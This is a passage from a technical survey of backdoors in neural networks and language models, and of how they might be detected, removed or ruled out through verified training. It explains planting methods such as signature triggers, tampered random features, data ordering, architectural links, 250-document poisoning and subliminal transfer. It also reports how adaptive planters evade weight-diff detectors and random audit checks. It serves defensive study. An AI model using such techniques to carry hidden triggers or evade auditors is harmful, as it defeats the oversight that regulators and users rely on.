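The most general result of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns the signature-based backdoors mentioned earlier, whose trigger is a digital signature that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. They prove that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart whose models behave exactly like those from the original procedure, except on inputs that contain a valid signature.

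The proof of black-box undetectability assumes that no efficient algorithm can forge a signature without the key. To tell the two models apart with queries, a tester has to find an input on which their outputs differ, and every such input contains a valid signature. A tester who found one without the key would therefore have forged a signature.

Even with a full description of the backdoored model, including its weights, there is no efficient way to find even one input on which it behaves differently from the original. Manual tests that try to provoke bad behaviour and automated searches for triggers both depend on finding such an input, so both will fail however well they are designed.

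The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. An investigator with logs of 1,000 attacks could prove that the model has a backdoor, but couldn't create a new attack to test whether a repair works beyond the logged cases.

Reading the weights may still expose this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures. An auditor who recognised that part could reject the model without learning a trigger.

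The theorem covers classifiers and models that output a single number, but the same idea should work for a language model if somebody can build the signature check into it. A supplier of open weights could try this, but an outsider who can only publish text on the web probably couldn't. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites Kaneko's argument that any way of planting such a check through training data is also a way of learning the check from examples. Nobody can therefore use data to plant a check that is too hard to learn, and if a check is learnable, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it.

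### How far the white-box theorems reach

The white-box theorems cover networks that are less like ordinary language models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for networks with one hidden layer of random features, when the planter tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Khilar also cites a result by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image models, including vision transformers, whose architecture is related to that of language models.

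Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, prove a version for neural networks in general. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Their theorem for language models also assumes there is a way to hide a secret code inside a normal-looking prompt.

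The theorem compares a scrambled network that has a backdoor with a scrambled network that doesn't. Ordinary language models aren't scrambled, so the theorem doesn't show that a backdoored model could be mistaken for one. An auditor could refuse any model that doesn't look ordinarily trained. The theorem also guarantees only that the scrambled network's size is polynomial in the original's, which could still be far too large if the original has billions of weights.

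None of these theorems covers an ordinarily trained language model or rules out an undetectable backdoor in one. A regulator can conclude that no inspection method will work on every possible network. It is still an open question whether some method works on every network that a real supplier could produce.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

An auditor could also leave the model unchanged and check each input as it arrives. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) analysed this kind of defence as a game in a 2024 paper.

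1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a class F of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

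The defender has a chance only because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that almost always agree and choose as the trigger an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function had the hidden behaviour and could only guess.

With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(F). VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights.

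The defender trains several new models on the suspect's answers to random inputs. Each new model is trained on so few inputs that they probably include none on which f* misbehaves. The defender then takes a majority vote of the new models on the input being checked, and flags that input if the suspect's answer differs.

For a model with 8 billion weights, ε would have to be well below 1 in 8 billion. The three-word trigger from the earlier calculation would appear in about 1 in 21 billion random requests, which is borderline. A four-word trigger would appear in about 1 in 200 trillion, easily rare enough. Very rare triggers defeat random testing, but they help this defender because the new models are less likely to learn the backdoor. These figures are a rough guide, because the bounds behind them are, as ARC notes, notoriously weak for neural networks. The strategy would also require training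 several replacements for the suspect model.

The favourable result doesn't apply to a supplier who plants a backdoor, because the supplier chooses the trigger. ARC was mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that, without any attacker, a model learns to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. ARC doubts the strategy would work against this either, because the model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaved, and training new models could reproduce the problem.

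If the defender has limited computing power, the attacker can win even with a random trigger. ARC proves, under cryptographic assumptions that again include obfuscation, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit so that no polynomial-time defender does more than negligibly better than guessing. The backdoored circuit differs from the original only on the trigger. Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient defence of this kind works on all networks.

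ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, though it warns that trained networks are already hard to understand in a looser sense. It also points out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could win easily, and that real defenders may be able to observe all of training, though a company that downloads a base model usually can't.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

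All of these impossibility results assume a planter with considerable skill. Against simpler backdoors, Khilar recovered triggers without even running the suspect model.

The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one and finds the vocabulary token to which this difference responds most strongly. Most of the raw signal has nothing to do with backdoors, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score stood out from its usual score in clean fine-tunes, of which five are enough. In one comparison on three backdoors, the method recovered all three triggers with this adjustment and none without it.

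The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities. Normally they gave the right capital even if the user suggested a wrong one, but they agreed with the user when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included similar phrases that didn't have this effect, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix. Khilar counted a success only if the top-ranked token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the trigger.

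The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before creating any of these triggers. But for six of the 14, earlier experiments with the same trigger designs had influenced which layers were read, so the other eight are the cleaner test.

Khilar then acted as a planter who knows how the test works, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. In one version, the planter's changes destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models. In another, all eight backdoors kept a success rate of 100 per cent, so a planter can evade the test without weakening the backdoor. A different kind of adaptive planter reduced recovery from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2, again with no loss of attack success.

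Finding a token with this method doesn't prove that the model has a working backdoor either. When the weights that the method examined were all reset to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time, so those weights contained a trace of the trigger but weren't needed for the backdoor to work. In a third model, the method still ranked the trigger first after the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor would therefore have to run the suspect model with the suggested token before drawing a conclusion.

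These are small experiments by one independent researcher on a single synthetic task, using models with at most about 500 million weights. Model size could matter a great deal. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.50.

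### Comparing a model with its base

Khilar's method is one form of model diffing, which means finding out what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several other forms on the same five backdoors, all planted in a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights. The methods compare the two models' weights, their internal activations on ordinary text, or their output probabilities. Each produces ranked lists of tokens. The score is the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of a word that describes the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for the model that adds facts about whales.

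The best method, which compares weights, ranked a suitable word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing output probabilities also put a whale word first for the ordinary whale backdoor. The model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but fine-tuning had made such words slightly more probable everywhere. In a variant designed to evade this comparison, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place, while the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. Other evasions hid backdoors from the weight comparisons but not from the comparisons of activations and outputs, and no method resisted every evasion.

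The scores overstate how useful these lists would be to a real auditor, because scoring depends on a target word that the experimenters chose in advance. For the whale backdoor, the best method's list began "whale", "the", "for", "t", "s". An auditor who wasn't looking for whales might overlook the first word.

The experimenters also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts but only normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The high ranks therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. In an audit of a safety stage, the same words would presumably rank near the top whether or not there was a backdoor, because safety fine-tuning is supposed to change refusals.

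### Behaviour that both models share

These comparisons all assume that the base model is clean. To see what happens if it isn't, write the base weights as W + H, where H is the part responsible for a hidden behaviour, and let S be the change made by safety fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model from the released model gives

(W + H + S) − (W + H) = S

so H cancels completely. The clean fine-tunes that Khilar uses for calibration would also contain H, because they start from the same base. A behaviour learned gradually during pretraining may not split neatly into W and H, but the result is the same, since everything that the two models share cancels.

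In a LoRA run, S is the adapter, the part of the model whose training the stage proof covers. Model diffing can therefore help an auditor check the safety stage for poisoned examples in the committed dataset, a problem the proof doesn't address. But neither model diffing nor the proof examines the base model.

A partial exception arises when fine-tuning changes the hidden behaviour. Some of the agent backdoors described earlier appeared only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the chat format, and in such a case S might contain some sign of the behaviour. But S contains no trace of the backdoor if the safety data never activate it, as with t = 0 in the two-weight model.

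An auditor could instead compare the base model with an earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run. This would work only if the checkpoint came from before the behaviour appeared, and the difference would also include everything else the model learned in between. None of the experiments above tested this.

Other methods don't need a clean reference, but each has its own requirements.

| Method | Needs a clean base model? | What else the auditor needs |
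|---|---|---|
| Reading a trigger from the weights | Yes | About five clean fine-tunes of that base |
| Comparing weights, activations or outputs | Yes | A way to recognise a suspicious word in the lists |
| Classifying adapters as clean or poisoned | Yes, the adapters must share one | Many labelled examples, 500 adapters per base model in one case |
| Searching for an input that produces a chosen bad output | No | A guess at the hidden behaviour |
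| Attribution | No | A suspicious output to explain |

Searches that run the suspect model are more relevant to base models, but their results vary widely. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, gradient-based search achieved a recall of about 0.16, no better than sampling random sentences. A more recent method detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives, but Khilar gives no figure for how it performs against an attacker who knows about it.

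Attribution traces an output back to the parts of the model that caused it. Khilar cites one attempt, using sparse autoencoders, that revealed triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. Attribution is also more useful for explaining a backdoor than for discovering it. The researchers who traced Gaperon's language switch through its layers already knew the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

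If an auditor can't find a backdoor, the developer may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of each input. This makes the outputs change smoothly, so a small change to the input can't flip the answer, whatever the model contains. But whoever planted the backdoor can get around this with a trigger that changes the input by more than the noise does, and adding more noise makes ordinary answers worse. It is also unclear how to apply the idea to text, where a trigger can be a whole phrase.

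A backdoor is easier to remove when its trigger is known. Khilar found that a small edit to the weights, based on the recovered trigger token, removed the backdoor, while every alternative in the same experiments failed. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same weights, this training may also damage the original backdoor.

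A decontamination study from August 2026 found that removing one newly added backdoor also cleared earlier ones in 19 of 21 cases. An auditor who had found one of several planted triggers could train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown ones would stop working too.

It isn't obvious why this should work, even when backdoors share weights. Suppose a trigger produces the output d·c, where d is how strongly the model detects that trigger and c is an output weight shared by all its backdoors. The unknown backdoor has d₁ = 1 and c = 1, so its output is 1. The developer trains in a second backdoor, with d₂ starting at 0, until its output d₂·c is also 1, then trains that output back down to 0.

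With very small gradient steps, c² and d₂² change by the same amount, so c² − d₂² stays at its starting value of 1. At the end, d₂·c = 0. Since c² = 1 + d₂² can't be zero, d₂ must be 0 and c must be 1 again, so the unknown backdoor is as strong as it was before the procedure.

A success rate of 19 in 21 therefore probably depends on something this model leaves out. Larger or noisier training steps might permanently damage the shared weights, or the removal examples might teach the network to ignore strange phrases in general. The explanation affects which backdoors would survive. If the network learns to ignore strange phrases, for instance, a backdoor triggered by an ordinary topic could survive.

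### What a high removal rate establishes

Nineteen successes in 21 cases is strong evidence that the procedure can remove backdoors that nobody targeted directly, but the success rate is less certain. If the cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 99 per cent. It would be wider if several cases shared a model or a type of trigger.

An auditor also can't tell whether the procedure worked on a particular model. Researchers can count failures because they know the earlier triggers and can measure the attack success rate before and after the procedure. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't take either measurement. The auditor can test whether the procedure removed the newly added backdoor, but has to infer its effect on any others from the published rate.

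That inference is unsafe if the planter can test backdoors against the removal procedure before release, just as a supplier can test them against safety training. Even if the procedure removes 90 per cent of the backdoors a planter might try, a planter who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that survives. In Khilar's results for detection, the same method's success rate fell from 14 of 14 to 0 of 16 once the planter knew about it.

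An auditor can still use the removal rate to update an estimate. The regulator in the earlier example put the chance of a surviving backdoor from the base model at 2 per cent. Suppose 1.5 percentage points of this come from accidents and careless planters, and 0.5 points from planters who would prepare for the removal procedure. If the procedure removes 90 per cent of the first group's backdoors and none of the second's, the estimate falls to 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 per cent.

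Cutting the estimate by two-thirds is probably worth some extra training. But raising the removal rate from 90 to 99 per cent would only bring the total down to about 0.52 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from planters who prepared. The auditor could reasonably report that the model is now much less likely to contain a backdoor of the kinds researchers have tested the procedure on. To make a stronger claim, the auditor would need to know who trained the base model and who else could have changed it.

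## What would have to be proved about pretraining

Pretraining has the same form as fine-tuning. If w_0 is the set of starting weights, C the pretraining corpus and s the randomness, the base model is

θ_0 = G(w_0; C, s)

where G is the declared procedure, including the architecture. A developer who wants to use pretraining as evidence for the precondition P has to prove something about each of these four things, because researchers have built backdoors by tampering with each one separately.

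### Random starting weights

If a developer could choose any w_0, it could commit to a model that already had a backdoor and prove an honest training run from there. This would leave the same gap as a stage proof, one stage earlier. The developer can close the gap by proving that w_0 came from a random number generator, because random numbers have no training history.

It isn't enough for the numbers to look random. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. In simplified form, the network classifies an input x by the sign of

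Σ w_j · cos(2π(g_j·x + b_j))

The learner draws the g_j and b_j at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the w_j. A dishonest learner changes how it draws the g_j. It picks a secret direction v and chooses every g_j so that g_j·v is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn:

cos(2π(g_j·(x + v) + b_j)) ≈ −cos(2π(g_j·x + b_j))

Every term changes sign, so the answer flips. The learner used the right data and trained the w_j exactly as declared. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to an auditor who also sees the training data and the random numbers. To tell the tampered g_j from honest ones, the auditor would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

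Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but nothing for deeper networks. Random Fourier features never change during training, whereas gradient descent changes every layer of a language model over many thousands of steps, and a pattern hidden in w_0 would have to survive all of them. Whether one could is an open question, but ruling it out takes little work compared with meeting the other requirements.

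They suggest three remedies:

- The verifier supplies the randomness.
- The learner proves that it sampled the randomness correctly.
- Several servers generate the randomness together by a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one of them is honest.

In a simple coin-flipping protocol, each server commits to a random string, then all the servers open their commitments and combine the strings bit by bit. The result is random if at least one server chooses its string honestly. The protocol also needs a rule for servers that refuse to open their string after seeing the others, since refusing can influence the outcome.

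For pretraining, a seed of 256 bits would be enough. A public algorithm can expand it into billions of starting weights, and the developer can prove that w_0 is the result. The developer should commit to the corpus before it learns the seed, so that it can't choose the corpus to suit the seed. It should also have to report abandoned runs. Otherwise it could keep requesting seeds until it got one it liked, which takes almost no compute before training begins.

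Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs apply only when a client outsources just the computation, and that a provider who also supplies expertise is much harder to check. A company that pretrains its own model supplies both the computation and the expertise.

### Correct updates in an order the trainer did not choose

The proof must also cover every update. If even one step were left unproved, the developer could replace the weights at that step with any others and train honestly from there. The proof must rule out text from outside the committed corpus too, because the poisoning experiments showed that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

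Even with the right data and correct arithmetic, the order of the examples can matter. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, work out the effect for N steps of plain gradient descent. To second order in the learning rate η, the weights end at

θ_1 − η Σ_j ∇L_j(θ_1) + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇²L_j(θ_1) ∇L_k(θ_1)

where L_j is the loss on batch j and ∇²L_j is its matrix of second derivatives. The sum multiplied by η is the same in any order. The double sum isn't, because it pairs each batch with the batches that came before it.

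To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to choose which examples go into a batch together. A training step uses only the combined gradient of its batch, so a set of ordinary images can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a set of poisoned ones. Shumailov and colleagues searched for such sets in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and used them to train an image classifier. The resulting trigger worked 91 per cent of the time if the attacker could see the model's losses, and 68 per cent if the attacker had to estimate them from a separate model. With altered images, the rate was 99 per cent. The standard deviations between runs were 13 and 19 points for the two attacks that used ordinary images.

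Inspecting the dataset could not have revealed this attack, since every image was genuine and correctly labelled. A proof that each example came from the committed dataset would also have been valid, and the private batch mode of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proves little more than that.

The evidence for text is weaker. Shumailov and colleagues did not test language models, and on a small classifier of news articles they tested only whether reordering could reduce accuracy. Reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but regrouping the articles into different batches cut it by 2 to 34 points.

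The remedy is to derive the order from a seed that the trainer did not choose. Even a trainer who could try a million seeds and pick one would gain only about 20 bits of control over the order, far less than the attack uses. Still, if the developer already needs a public seed for w_0, it can easily use the same one for the order.

### A known architecture and known serving code

A backdoor in the architecture doesn't depend on the weights, so untampered starting weights, untampered data and correct updates don't remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* tested this by retraining classifiers from scratch. The attacker supplied models trained on CIFAR-10, and the defender replaced all the weights with new random ones and trained on photographs of faces. Two kinds of backdoor in the original weights disappeared. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy by a factor of eight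 when the trigger was present, leaving the model no better than chance.

The modified architecture contained an extra connection from the raw image to a late layer, which contributed almost nothing unless the image contained a small checkerboard pattern. The model otherwise looked normal, with 80.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 81.4 per cent for a clean model. If the connection had often been active during training, the other weights could have learned to cancel it. The experiments used only image classifiers, and the backdoor only made them fail, so the results don't show that an architecture could make a language model comply with harmful requests.

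A verifier can check for extra connections if the architecture is public. If it is secret, the developer would have to prove that it belongs to a published family of standard designs. Checking it against a list of permitted operations isn't enough, since the backdoor used only common components.

The code that runs the finished model would also have to be verified. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes backdoors that can leak or change other users' answers when a server processes several requests in one batch. A customer who downloads the weights can check their hash and use trusted code, but one who only has access through a server would need proofs of individual answers. The fastest system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

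### A design for proving pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for a proof of frontier pretraining. In their plan, an auditor would check a random sample of the run during or after training.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that fixes the starting weights, the corpus and a private description of the architecture and procedure.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed corpus. The trainer runs one full training step on them from w_0 and proves that it did so correctly. They call this the genesis proof.
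3. During training, the graphics cards hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes in a chain. Separate devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines.
4. Once the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a secret seed that determines which steps, layers and numbers to check. The trainer reruns those parts and proves that they match the published hashes.

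Without the network devices, a trainer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor commits to the seed before training but keeps it secret until the chain is complete, because a trainer who knew it could limit any cheating to places that nobody would check.

The proofs cover the actual floating-point arithmetic of the graphics cards. They are affordable because the auditor checks only some entries of each large matrix product. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 entries misses all of them is about 10^-20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 graphics cards about seven hours and cost 14,000 dollars.

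They estimate that the system, which nobody has built, would add 2 to 10 per cent to the training budget. The largest part comes from making the graphics cards give exactly the same result every time, which they measured at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, but on a model with 7 billion weights and only eight cards. The 36-month estimate for a proof of concept depends on progress on thirteen open problems. By their own account, the riskiest is proving the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic for a transformer with even a million weights, which nobody had done. If that were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

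The design also leaves out a good deal of current practice:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token
- reinforcement learning after pretraining
- training spread over several data centres
- traffic between graphics cards inside the same machine

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add all of these without starting again. But the first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, which are an important part of the frontier. They give DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as examples.

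| Requirement | What the design provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | A hash of w_0 and one proved step from it | Proof that w_0 is random |
| Correct updates | Random checks of steps | A few false steps can escape |
| No data outside the commitment | Random checks of inputs against the corpus | A few extra documents can escape |
| Order not chosen by the trainer | Batches follow from a committed seed | The trainer's own description contains the seed |
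| Known architecture | A hash and a fixed list of operations | The auditor can't see how the operations connect |
| Known serving code | Nothing | Separate proofs of the model's answers |

The missing proof of the starting weights, w_0, is the most surprising gap because it looks like one of the easiest to close. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this proof as a later upgrade, outside their main theorem. They still need an exact public specification of how to generate and round the starting weights.

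### How many false steps a random check finds

If a share α of the steps is false and the auditor checks k random steps, the probability of missing every false one is about (1 − α)^k. Take a run of 100,000 steps, of which 100 are false. With 1,000 checks, the auditor finds at least one false step with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

| False steps out of 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 checks find at least one |
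|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

Random checks work very well against a developer who lies about the size of the whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed the scheme mainly to enforce limits on computing power, and a developer who greatly exceeds such a limit must falsify many steps. Backdoors are much harder to catch. A developer could train a backdoor into a copy of the model elsewhere and swap in the altered weights at one step, which the auditor would have a 1 per cent chance of noticing.

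The figures in the table also hold only if each check covers the whole step. At 14,000 dollars each, 1,000 full checks would cost 14 million dollars, or 14 per cent of the 100-million-dollar training budget used in the estimates. The 2 to 10 per cent figure includes only ten full checks. The other checks are cheaper but cover only single operations or layers, so they can easily miss an error elsewhere in the step.

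If a trainer adds 250 undeclared documents, one in each of 250 steps, 1,000 perfect checks would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a check of random positions can miss a single document in a large batch. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so in a batch of 4 million tokens, a check of 4,605 random positions would hit the document 86 per cent of the time. This lowers the overall chance to 88 per cent. If the trainer instead puts 25 documents in each of ten steps, the chance is at most 10 per cent. That might weaken the backdoor, though, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs more poisoned documents in total when many of them share a batch.

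The auditor could remove this uncertainty by requiring a proof of every step, but proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion at the estimated price. Folding the proofs together, as Kaizen does, would still require the trainer to prove each step. Random checks may still deter a company that would lose its business if caught, but they are less likely to deter an insider who needs only one false step and doesn't expect anyone to trace it.

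### Harmful documents in an honestly declared corpus

Suppose a developer could prove every step of pretraining, with random starting weights, a public data order and a standard architecture. The proof would then establish that θ_0 is what G produces from the committed corpus. If an outsider had put 250 poisoned documents on the web and the developer had collected them, the committed corpus would include them, and training correctly on that corpus would produce the backdoor.

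The developer would therefore have to show that the corpus is harmless. If a reviewer reads a random 1 per cent of it, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 250 documents is

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92 per cent

This sounds reassuring, but the reviewer also has to recognise the document. If the reviewer recognises only one poisoned document in ten, each of the 250 has a 0.1 per cent chance of being read and recognised, and the chance of finding any falls to

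1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22 per cent

Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-weight models on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents at 1,680 tokens each. Reading a 1 per cent sample of 1.55 million documents, at one minute each, would take about 13 years of full-time work. If the reviewer also wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, they would raise about 1,550 false alarms and could expect to find 0.25 poisoned documents.

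Finding a single poisoned document would be very valuable, though, because the developer could then search the entire corpus for the same phrase, remove every match and train again. The commitment would also let the developer prove which documents it had removed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer use a random sample to prove that a public classifier flags less than a declared share of the corpus. They would use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one. Here, 250 of the 155 million documents are poisoned. To measure a share that small with 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 880 billion samples, thousands of times more than there are documents. A bound designed for rare events would need only about 2.9 million samples, provided that none were flagged. Even then, the result would apply only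 to documents that the classifier can recognise.

### Influence that does not show in the text

Some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader could recognise as the cause. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

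A short calculation explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let the teacher's weights be θ + Δ and the student's θ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For small Δ, the outputs differ by about JΔ. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this change with Δ is

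Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so imitating the teacher on any subject, even random numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. Some of that movement can carry the love of cats with it.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a fragile product of LoRA. In their experiments on open chat models, it was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

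Later results contradict the claim about LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned all 160 million weights of a base model with plain gradient descent and found the effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, from a teacher whose internal activations the researchers had altered. The effect seems sensitive to training settings, but it doesn't require LoRA.

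Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, corpora and architectures, which the calculation above doesn't explain. This transfer was usually much weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. In that case, 97 per cent of the students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control model did, typically by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and a different data order, only 19 per cent did, typically by 0.8 points, though in one case by 61.

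Another of their experiments is more troubling for anyone who reviews data. They counted how often the teacher's answers began with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers independently at those frequencies. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original preference in the 160-million-weight models, and 5 to 36 per cent in models with about a billion weights. Because each list was a set of random draws, the signal existed only in the frequencies across the whole dataset. If a reviewer reads such lists one at a time, the chance of recognising a harmful one is essentially zero rather than one in ten.

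Ordinary prose can carry the same kind of signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher model paraphrased texts faithfully, and a student model was trained on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points even when they contradicted the preference.

These experiments show that a filter can't establish that a dataset is harmless just by looking at what each document is about. They don't show that a pretraining corpus can be harmful in this way, because Tang et al. and Nief et al. fine-tuned existing models on data from a single biased teacher, and the traits were mostly harmless preferences. In a web corpus, text from any one model is mixed with much other text, which probably weakens the effect.

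*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where synthetic text came from and testing the model that wrote it. A developer who generates its own synthetic data could prove which committed model produced each document. The developer would then need evidence that this model had no hidden behaviour, which is the original problem for a different model. For text collected from the web, the developer usually cannot tell which model, if any, wrote it.

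### Certificates against poisoned data

Instead of showing that the corpus is clean, a developer could try to prove that a limited number of bad documents would make no difference. Researchers call such methods certified defences.

An early version is in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), which calculates an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack in a broad family could cause when a defender removes outliers and then trains a classifier. On film reviews, 3 per cent of poisoned data could raise the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent, while two image datasets were much more resistant. But the limit is on the average loss, and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion has almost no effect on that average, so a low limit would not rule it out.

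*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives a certificate for each answer of a classifier. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can influence only the model that trained on its part. If the most popular answer leads by more than 2m votes, then m inserted examples can't change the result, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

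Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents this way would require it to lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to pretrain at least 501 models, even if they always agreed. Each model would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights instead of 13 billion. The certificate would be valid, but the models would be too small for most customers.

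Other methods certify a single model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a region that must contain the final weights if the attacker changes no more than a fixed number of training examples. If every set of weights in the region gives the right answer, the attacker can't change that answer. But uncertainty about the weights after one training step makes the next gradient uncertain too, so the region tends to grow over a long run. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) replaces such estimates with an exact search, which certifies a model if and only if no permitted attack succeeds. Such searches can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, so they are unpromising for large models.

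*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first certified guarantees for models that generate text. The guarantees cover instruction following, preference learning and tool use, which normally come after pretraining. This is the closest certified defences have come to large language models, but no published certificate appears to cover the pretraining of a model with billions of weights.

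All the certificates also require the number of poisoned examples to stay within a limit. A proof of training could show that a developer had followed a certified procedure. But if the certificate allows for 250 poisoned documents, the developer still needs a reason from outside the proof to believe that nobody put 300 into the corpus.

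## What can be certified while the base model stays unproved

A developer that can't prove pretraining can offer a regulator other evidence. It can prove how far fine-tuning moved the weights, or prove the released model's score on a surprise test. It can start from a base model whose training others can repeat, or have secure hardware sign the training log. It can also train fresh weights to copy the old model. None of these establishes the precondition P, and each fails to rule out different hidden behaviours, so a certificate should list them as separate claims.

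### A bounded change from a trusted base

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose zero-knowledge proofs about the drift Δ = W* − W_0, where W_0 is a weight matrix in the base model and W* is the same matrix after fine-tuning. A policy agreed in advance sets one or more limits for each matrix:

- the norm (overall size) of Δ is at most ε
- the rank of Δ is at most r, as it is for a LoRA update of rank r
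- at most k entries of Δ differ from zero

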